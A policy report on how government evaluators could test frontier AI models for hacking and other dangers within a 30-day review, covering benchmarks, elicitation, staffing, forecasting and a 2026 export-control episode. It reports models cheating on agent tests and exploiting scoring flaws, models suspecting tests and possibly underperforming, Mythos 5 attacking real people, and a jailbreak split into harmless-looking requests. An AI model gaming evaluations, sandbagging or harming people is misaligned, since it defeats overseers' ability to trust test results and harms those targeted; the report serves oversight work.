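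The model also has to work as well on the testers' system as it does on the developer's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simple way to check this. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai, the developer, seemed to serve that version to users. It then repeated two of Z.ai's tests and got matching scores, which made a faulty installation unlikely. To do the same check on an unreleased model, testers need the developer to supply comparable scores.

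The quick automated pass uses existing benchmarks and standard agent software. It is mainly meant to show where the model may be close to a dangerous level, so the specialists can concentrate there. One of CAISI's teams builds software for this kind of large, fast evaluation, according to NIST.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model can score badly because the testers prompted it poorly. GLM-5.2's scores on high-school mathematics problems were 5–10% lower until CAISSI used a short prompt from Z.ai that contained no mathematics but told the model how to lay out its answer. CAISSI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in instructions, agent software and computing budgets.

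Evaluators choose the budget, which limits how many tokens, or chunks of text, a model can read and write during a task. CAISSI counts all the tokens written, plus 23% of the distinct tokens read and 2% of all tokens read, including repeats. A run in which the model wrote 400,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 1 million were distinct, would count as 830,000. That is within the 1 million that CAISSI allowed for its harder software and hacking tasks. A model that needed twice as much would fail, and officials could wrongly conclude that it was incapable of the task.

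Refusals can also lower a score. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models without their developers' external filters, but it did not remove the refusals built in by training. Its figures may therefore still understate what those models could do for someone who had removed the refusals. Testers can at least count refusals separately from failed attempts and, if there are many, ask for a version that refuses less often.

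The schedule assigns three people to elicitation for six days. They try different prompts, tools and budgets on a small set of practice tasks, then use the best combination on new tasks to avoid tuning the set-up to the scored questions.

Specialists in breaking into computers run the expert-led tests. They give the model an open-ended goal on a realistic target and watch where it gets stuck. They can fix a crashed tool and continue the test. If the model cannot find a way in, a hint may show how much it was missing, but they have to report any success after a hint separately.

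### A realistic target and its faults

UK AISI published the newest large hacking test on December 1, 2026. Its target was Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier targets, the designers left a weak route for models to find. For Zero Energy, they followed standard security practice, had experts review the design and did not deliberately leave a way in.

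UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 at a median cost of about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models approached the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

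Twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000, but the network took five months to design, build and secure. No agency could start such a project when a model arrives and finish within 30 days. UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used.

A configuration mistake in the test gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than the designers intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from that position, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

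The test also can't show whether a live security team would have caught the models, or how quickly, because nobody was watching Zero Energy for intruders. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no real users or cloud systems. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed, but UK AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts.

### Measuring how much the model helps people

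An uplift study gives two groups of people the same task and lets only one group use the model. Many attackers will work with a model rather than leave it to work alone for hours, so the study resembles some real threats more closely than an automated test does. It is also the slowest step, so it starts on day 4 and runs until day 17.

Suppose 60 computer science students try to break into a practice network, and 12 of the 30 with the model succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 without it. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 23 points, so chance could explain it. With 200 students, the margin would be about 12 points. A center would have to recruit that many people before the 30 days began and get them to keep an unreleased model secret. In biology, where the task might take weeks of laboratory work, even a well-prepared study probably would not fit into 30 days.

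The study also has to begin before the elicitation team has found the best settings, so the participants might use a weaker set-up than a determined attacker would a few months later. Waiting until day 12 would fix this but leave the participants only six days to work. The better compromise for a short review is a small study of the tasks where the model performed best in the automated pass, with a larger study after release.

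### Reading transcripts and checking with the developer

A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including the model's written reasoning, its commands and the results. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would produce 400 transcripts. At 20 minutes per transcript, one person would need almost 17 working days to read them all, and the schedule allows 14. A long attack can take much more than 20 minutes to follow.

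Software therefore has to do some of the sorting. According to NIST, CAISI built AI tools to analyze transcripts, and in December 2025 it published lessons from using them and an account of how models cheat on agent tests. When Anthropic looked for further cases of unintended internet access, a simple scan for web addresses and similar signs flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person should still read every surprising success and a sample of the failures. A day of this reading early in the schedule can reveal a broken task before evaluators spend a week running tests on it.

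On day 18 the testers take their main results to the developer, whose engineers may recognize an installation problem that the testers missed. The testers should repeat any run that the developer disputes, but they do not have to accept the company's account. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that could not have leaked into training data.

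The developer also has to explain what may change before launch. Thesis9 reports that UK AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that OpenAI told The Guardian it then released the model with tighter safeguards. UK AISI had switched off the hacking safeguards for its test, so the tighter safeguards do not undermine its finding about the model's ability. But the result does not show what a customer can get the public version to do. A late increase in ability would matter more, since extra training in the last two weeks could make a model better at hacking than the version the government tested. To catch that, testers can record exactly which version they had and rerun perhaps 50 short tasks on the released one.

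The testers spend the last five days writing the report. Besides the scores, it needs to list the model version, the safeguards, the tools, the spending limits and every fault they found. Without these details, a later team could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better set-up. In July, for example, CAISSI published two different scores for the same model, GLM-5.2, on a hacking benchmark: 21.4% in its assessment of that model and 24% in a comparison with another model.

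### CAISSI's published assessments

CAISI's detailed public reports are mostly about Chinese models. In September 2025 it evaluated several DeepSeek models and found they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST. In November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on November 6, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro took its place in April 2026, about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

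The eight-month figure comes from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 20% chance at a task (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%. Testers can then look up when an American model first reached a similar ability.

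Summarizing each model's ability as a single number lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, and saves time because a model can skip some tasks. CAISI estimated one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking scores, about 32%, from only part of a benchmark. But a single number hides unusual strengths. When GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, it matched an American model from December 2025 overall, which put it about six months behind. In hacking, it matched one from February, about four months behind.

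The GLM-5.2 assessment is the best public guide to what CAISSI can do in about three weeks. It is dated July 8, 22 days after the model's release, and NIST published it on July 17. It covers nine ability benchmarks, including two for hacking, as well as the model's refusals and its resistance to hijacking by outsiders. A selection of the results shows why several benchmarks are useful:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
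|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: writing attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF Archive Diamond: difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language, private tasks | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing public software | 75% | 81% | 90% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but not on the hacking puzzles, so a team with time for only one of these tests could have ranked the models wrongly. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Leaked answers may explain part of that difference, though the tasks also differ in difficulty.

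### What a one-week test leaves out

Moonshot AI released another model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026. Seven days later, the American and British centers, which had previously worked together on an unreleased model, published a joint assessment. This time they ran only a few hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the narrow selection to the way the model was hosted, not to a lack of time, but it still gives a rough idea of what evaluators can produce in a week.

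The centers tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It scored 32% but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The centers also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 company machines with a planted 32-step route that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

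Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A rushed team might have run only three attempts. If the model's true success rate is 10%, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three would have failed, in which case the team would have missed that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own.

A short test is most likely to mislead about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISSI's 30 plainly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. A team that had time only for the 30 requests would have reported fairly good safeguards. I expect that mistake to be common in one-week tests, because single requests are much quicker to run than multi-step tasks.

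Most of the cuts lower the score. With less elicitation and fewer attempts, testers see less of what the model can do, and with less time to read transcripts, they miss tasks that were impossible to solve. Officials can therefore rely on a high score from a one-week test much more than on a low one.

### Models that suspect a test

Some tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would sabotage its work if given the chance. AISI considers this much harder than measuring ability. One reason is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

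In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* puts the figure at about 29% in Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview, released in April. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show how fast awareness has grown. In the earlier tests, the model most often suspected it was being tested in the scenarios that mattered most, such as those about resisting shutdown.

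A model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily believe it is being tested or act on that belief. But if it considers the possibility in almost every run, testers have few other runs for comparison. Suppose it behaves well in all of 100 runs. Normally that would rule out a misbehavior rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. If testers count only the 4 runs without any sign of suspicion, they can rule out only rates above about 53%. The model may have suspected a test even in those 4, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

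A model's success on a test is easier to interpret than a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network, so it has at least that much skill, whether or not it suspected a simulation. A failure might only mean that the model suspected a test and didn't try its hardest. Testers can look for unexplained drops in performance between similar tasks and compare the result with the developer's records.

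*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. Mythos 5 acted against real people in UK AISI's July test, which showed that a model can be wrong about this. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

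Good behavior in an evaluation is harder to interpret than bad behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these tests. The newer models could be better trained or more aware of being tested, and the improved scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

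More realistic tests help for a while. In late 2025, models could not reliably distinguish UK AISI's simulated coding sessions from real ones. In AISI's later tests, which included Mythos Preview, all the models could tell them apart when asked. Testers can also run the same scenario in more and less realistic versions. If a model misbehaves more often in the realistic version, its good behavior in the less realistic one deserves little weight. If the rates match, that is mildly reassuring, provided the model was less suspicious in the realistic version. Records of real use after release would be better evidence than either version, but they arrive after the 30 days.

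## Keeping up with new models and rising capabilities

A team can follow a 30-day schedule for testing one model if it has no others to test, but in the autumn of 2026 it would have had a backlog. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

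Evaluators can fall behind in three ways: they can build up a backlog, their tests can become too easy, and models can become more capable between testing and use. More staff would shorten a backlog but would not make the scores from an outdated test informative.

### The queue for testing

A developer that releases four models in seven weeks is releasing about 30 a year. Multiplying that rate by the length of a review in years gives the average number of models under test. With 30-day reviews, that is 30 × 30/365, or about 2.5 models. Five developers releasing models at the same rate would keep an average of about 12 under test.

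Suppose a hacking test takes 24 person-weeks, the amount of work in the illustrative 30-day schedule. Testing the five developers' 150 models would take 3,600 person-weeks a year. An evaluator works about 44 weeks a year, so the center would need about 82 evaluators for hacking alone. Biology and chemistry tests requiring the same amount of work would raise the total to about 245. At IFP's rates, the administration's 2027 request for CAISSI would pay for about 59 people, including managers and support staff.

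A team sized for the average week would be too small in busy periods. If releases came at random, more than 18 models would be under test about 5% of the time. Testing 18 at once would take about 100 evaluators, compared with 69 at work in an average week. Real releases probably cluster more than random ones would, because developers respond to each other's launches.

A total of 150 is a high estimate, since Google's pace may not last and many releases are not their developer's most capable model. UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements with developers, or about 23 a year. But testing even 50 models a year would take 27 evaluators for hacking tests alone.

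The center therefore needs a triage rule to decide how much testing each model gets. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. A rule for testing hacking ability could start with a quick automated pass on every model. In the 30-day schedule, handling intake, connecting the model and running the automated pass takes 14 person-days. A model would get the full test if it scored close to the best model so far, or if its developer had trained it specially for security work, as Google did with 3.5 Flash Cyber. The threshold for a full test should be lower for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

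The table shows the savings if 30 of the 150 models went on to the full test.

| Approach | Person-weeks a year | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Full hacking test for all 150 models | 3,600 | 82 |
| Quick pass for all, full test for 30 | 1,080 | 25 |
| Quick pass for all, full test for 30 plus 10 of the others at random | 1,290 | 29 |

Triage saves about 70% of the work, but the quick pass will miss some dangerous models because testers have not yet found the settings that bring out their best performance. If 20 of the 150 were dangerous and the quick pass caught 90% of them, two dangerous models a year would not get the full test. Testing 10 of the other 120 at random would have a 16% chance of finding at least one of them. The random tests are still worth doing, but they could take years to show that the threshold for full testing was too high, so the center should set it low from the start.

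Extra staff also can't make up for poor access. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection with other testing groups and soon reach its usage limit, so a second team on the same connection would mostly wait for the first.

### Tests that models outgrow

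UK AISI has a set of short hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. Six have estimates of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once testers removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Testers can still use these tasks to show that a model is at least as good as Mythos Preview, but not to measure how much better it is.

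Private questions protect a test from leaks but don't stop it from becoming too easy. UK AISI developed its own chemistry and biology questions. People with biology PhDs score 40–50% on the biology set. A model first outscored them in 2024, and later models have beaten them by a wide margin.

Some high scores come from cheating. According to NIST, when CAISI searched the records of its own agent tests, it found that some models had obtained the solution improperly and some had exploited flaws in the scoring. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers need to rule out cheating before they retire a test as too easy, since they may only need to repair the scoring.

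Harder tests can be expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a tougher version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. The company's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty flaws would cost $2.5–5 million, up to almost a fifth of CAISI's 2027 budget request. A government tester would also have to keep the flaws secret from the software's makers for the test to stay useful, while the Treasury's clearinghouse was trying to get similar flaws repaired.

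In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that deals with leaks of test data by testing models on data their developers have never seen. Outside organizations supply a private dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (NIST, 2026) describes four phases of growth, ending with a large and growing number of tests and models. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, full automation and enough security to handle sensitive but unclassified data.

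NIST's AITE platform began with three tests and results from one model. The tests ask models to analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. None measures a model's ability to hack or help with weapons. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a weak model could delay the test of a dangerous one. The platform provides clean comparisons between models, and CAISSI could copy its arrangement with data providers, but in its present form it would contribute little to a 30-day security review.

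This record is hard to reconcile with IFP's claim that evaluation suites "can run for many years before needing major updates". Models beat UK AISI's Zero Energy network the first time it was used. The growth in models' abilities also suggests that suites will need updating sooner. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. If models can now reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, a suite with tasks of up to 12 hours would last about 17 months at that rate. To last five years, a suite would need tasks of about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work.

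IFP's claim is more plausible for the software that runs the tests, and for questions that don't get easier as models improve, such as whether a Chinese model repeats propaganda. For hacking, a center needs permanent staff to build new tests. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each task in *TasteVal*, their benchmark of AI research skill, took about 30 hours to design and build. At that rate, replacing a 400-task suite every 17 months would take about five people working full time, not counting the work of collecting human baselines. Building realistic networks like Zero Energy would take many more people.

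Better scoring can keep a test useful for longer as models improve. TasteVal's tasks have no pass mark, and for most of them the best possible score is a theoretical limit far above what the experts achieved. Breaking into a network is harder to score this way, but testers can record the cost of each success. On Zero Energy, for example, testers could distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra by cost but not by success rate.

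### Abilities that grow after the test

UK AISI tracks models' hacking ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, which is a reason to doubt the Frontier Model Forum's testimony that the new models were in line with expectations. UK AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

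The estimate depends heavily on how much compute testers allow. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The larger budget also raised the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. UK AISI published these figures before it tested GPT-6 Astra.

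TasteVal also found rapid growth. Jaffe and Sherburn had models design AI experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. They compared each model with the best human expert on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time, a ratio of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores, regardless of the computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months. An official could therefore reach very different conclusions about how fast AI is improving from the same experiments, depending on the measure used. TasteVal measures research skill rather than a direct danger, but models that are good at AI research could speed up the arrival of more dangerous ones.

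The table shows how much the best available models would improve after a test at three of these rates.

| Time since the test | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |

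A 30-day review loses little to this growth, but a year-old threshold may be badly out of date.

Developers can also improve a model without changing its name. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer version. This version took over "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Officials who relied on the first results would have underestimated the newer version.

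Even a model that never changes can become more dangerous as computing gets cheaper, because an attack that is too expensive for a criminal on the day of the test may be affordable a year later. No model that UK AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Developers also use their models before anyone outside can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A full 30-day review ending on the day of the announcement would have begun after at least 12 days of internal availability. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. US testers have no legal right to see models at that stage.

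### Automation and AI assistants

Automated tests are the cheapest way to shorten the queue. NAAIMES describes them as particularly valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review. It also warns that automation leads testers to focus on abilities that a program can easily score. A program can check whether a model stole a file, but not whether its plan for a laboratory procedure would work. Automation will therefore probably help more with hacking tests than with biology tests.

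Long tasks also make automated tests expensive. UK AISI found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, ten attempts at each of 400 tasks would cost up to $20,000 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to $400,000 with a limit of 50 million.

Testers can avoid some of that cost. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. UK AISI is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. That would save the most money, but a cheap run might give no sign of an ability that appears only after 30 million tokens. CAISI could also borrow more of UK AISI's software. UK AISI spent two years building its testing system and has published a guide to it, with code for some parts, that other organizations can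 use as a model.

AI systems can also help read test transcripts. If 30 full tests a year each produced 400 transcripts, and each transcript took 20 minutes to read, people would spend 4,000 hours a year reading them, which is more than two full-time jobs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents AI tools as a way to make better use of evaluators' time. CAISI used such a tool to find the cheating in its agent tests, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported.

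Checking flagged cases catches false alarms but not the cases the tool missed. TasteVal has the same weakness. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 checked every run for rule-breaking, and people reviewed everything it flagged. The auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's own final submissions. That may well be correct, but a model could overlook tricks it tends to use. Evaluators should use an assistant from a different developer and also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 60 and find no cheating, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged transcripts contain any.

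### Testing more than once

IFP wants CAISSI to continuously evaluate both foreign and American models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Defense Department keep testing AI systems after buying them. Both approaches would catch updates that a single test before release would miss.

Repeat tests take much less work than first ones because the model is already connected. If CAISSI reran 50 short tasks every month on each of 40 widely used models, and each model took two person-days, the work would occupy between four and five full-time evaluators. They should compare each result with the original test as well as with the previous month's, or they could miss a slow rise. A sudden jump would trigger a longer test.

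Testers need a new safeguards-reduced version of a model to find out whether an update raised its underlying ability, and the developer has to tell them when it changes the model. Monthly runs would also create more chances for test questions to end up in the developer's logs, so testers would need either an agreement to delete the logged questions or a steady supply of new tasks. A center that tests continuously on a single platform cannot test at all if that platform fails. The repairs during UK AISI's 2026 pause also occupied several of its teams.

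Some evaluators want testing to start much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or a company's internal tests, Axios reported. The Hugging Face breach supports this argument. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. The article calls for government evaluation teams inside and alongside the companies, and says an earlier team lacked the money and access to do this.

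A government team inside a company could test unfinished versions of a model every few weeks and see how employees use it. But an unfinished model may score poorly because it has not yet learned to use tools, so a low score would be weak evidence about the final version. The government would also need a separate team for each developer, and putting four people at each of five companies would take 20 experienced evaluators away from the main queue. Until the center is larger, it makes more sense to visit a company when its own tests show a large jump in capability.

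### Forecasts and advance notice

Forecasts give an agency time to hire, build tests and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. CAISI's Frontier Assessment team already studies how models' abilities may develop, according to NIST. To forecast well, the team needs results from many models tested under the same conditions. UK AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this reason, even though it knew that tests under that limit understated what models could do.

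Suppose officials want to know when models will reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Reaching that level from a two-hour horizon requires 4.3 doublings. That would take 35 months if the horizon doubles every eight months, 20 months if it doubles every 4.7 months, and 13 months if it doubles every three months. From the 14-hour horizon that UK AISI measured with the larger budget, it would take only about seven months at the middle rate. These forecasts are too uncertain for choosing a hiring date, but under all of them a test built around 12-hour tasks needs a replacement soon.

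Forecasts are more useful for estimating how long defenders have, once testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, before open-weight models match it. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A utility that learned of a new kind of attack in January should therefore plan to have its defenses ready by May.

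Developers could improve these forecasts by telling the government about large training runs before they begin. A useful notice would give the expected computing power, when employees would start using the model, and any special training in hacking or biology. Five months' notice would have been enough to build a network like Zero Energy. The designers would still have to aim well above existing models' abilities, because the horizon would roughly double while they worked.

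Under the current voluntary system, developers would have to agree to this. They might hesitate, since a training schedule is valuable to competitors and a leak could affect a company's share price. California and New York require large developers by law to plan for the risks of internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues explain, but a federal testing team would not learn from a risk plan when to expect a model.

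Training plans also change. A run may fail, finish late or produce a weaker model than the company expected, and an agency that had reserved nine evaluators for March might not need them until June. The company should therefore update its notice every month. The notice should also cover further training of existing models, even if that training is too small to count as a new run.

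## Reporting results and protecting the evaluators' independence

A test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose that on day 12 of a review, evaluators find that a new model will take over a simulated hospital network if they split the attack into small requests that each look harmless. The table lists who needs to be told about this finding.

| Recipient | What it should receive | When | What it can do |
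|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The full record, including the prompts, the model version and the settings | The same day | Improve the safeguards, limit access or delay the release |
| Cleared officials at the White House, the NSA and Commerce | How serious the finding is, how certain the evaluators are, and any secret evidence | Within a day | Ask the developer to wait, or use existing powers such as export controls |
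| CISA | The weakness in the network and how to repair it, without the prompts | Before the release | Order civilian agencies to make repairs, and advise private hospitals |
| Congress | The finding, who received it and what they did, with a classified annex | Every three months, or at once if the finding is serious | Question officials, change budgets or pass a law |
| The public | The scores, the method and whether the developer fixed the problem | Once a fix is in place | Choose another model, or point out mistakes in the test |

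No law requires those who receive a finding to act on it. Evaluators should tell the developer first, because only the developer can change the model's safeguards. But officials should get their report within a day even if the developer disputes the result. Otherwise, a developer could delay a warning by objecting to it.

Officials also need to know how serious the finding is, and governments and developers have no common scale for that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. To compare the new model with existing tools, the evaluators in the example would have to try the same requests on a few public models. If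 those models also took over the hospital network, delaying the new one would protect very little.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, the US government restricted two models without publishing any such comparison. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations that used it to defend their software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

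Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him.

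On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had shut off both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

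Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by June 14, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with the company and officials the next day. The talks ended on June 16 without an agreement. On June 26, Commerce dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

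According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. An administration official later told Axios that another company's jailbreak had alarmed the government, that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defenses. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives a different explanation. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organizations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

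These explanations require different evidence. Evaluators can measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, but only intelligence work can show whether a telecommunications company is sharing its access with China. If concern about the company drove the decision, officials had less reason to consult CAISSI.

The dispute over the jailbreak, however, was one that evaluators could settle. Anthropic reported that less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable. Fable had written code to exploit a flaw in only one case, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous abilities. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but CAISSI could have repeated the comparison, probably within a day or two.

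On Anthropic's proposed scale, the jailbreak would score low for what it added to existing tools. But by the company's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. That takes little effort and is easy to discover, so the other scores might have been higher.

### How much the tests influenced the decision

CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but the decision began with a remark by a company executive. Transformer cites Politico's list of the officials who discussed the White House's first response:

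- Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director
- Bessent and Lutnick
- Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls
- Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary
- Richard Walters, a deputy chief of staff
- Walker Barrett, a policy assistant

Nobody from CAISSI is on the list, and Fall's technical meetings came three days after the controls. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, does not oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent and Cairncross were at odds because Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. In a dispute like that, one side can easily use an evaluator's finding against the other.

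Transformer also notes that the safety documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with their new models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not publish.

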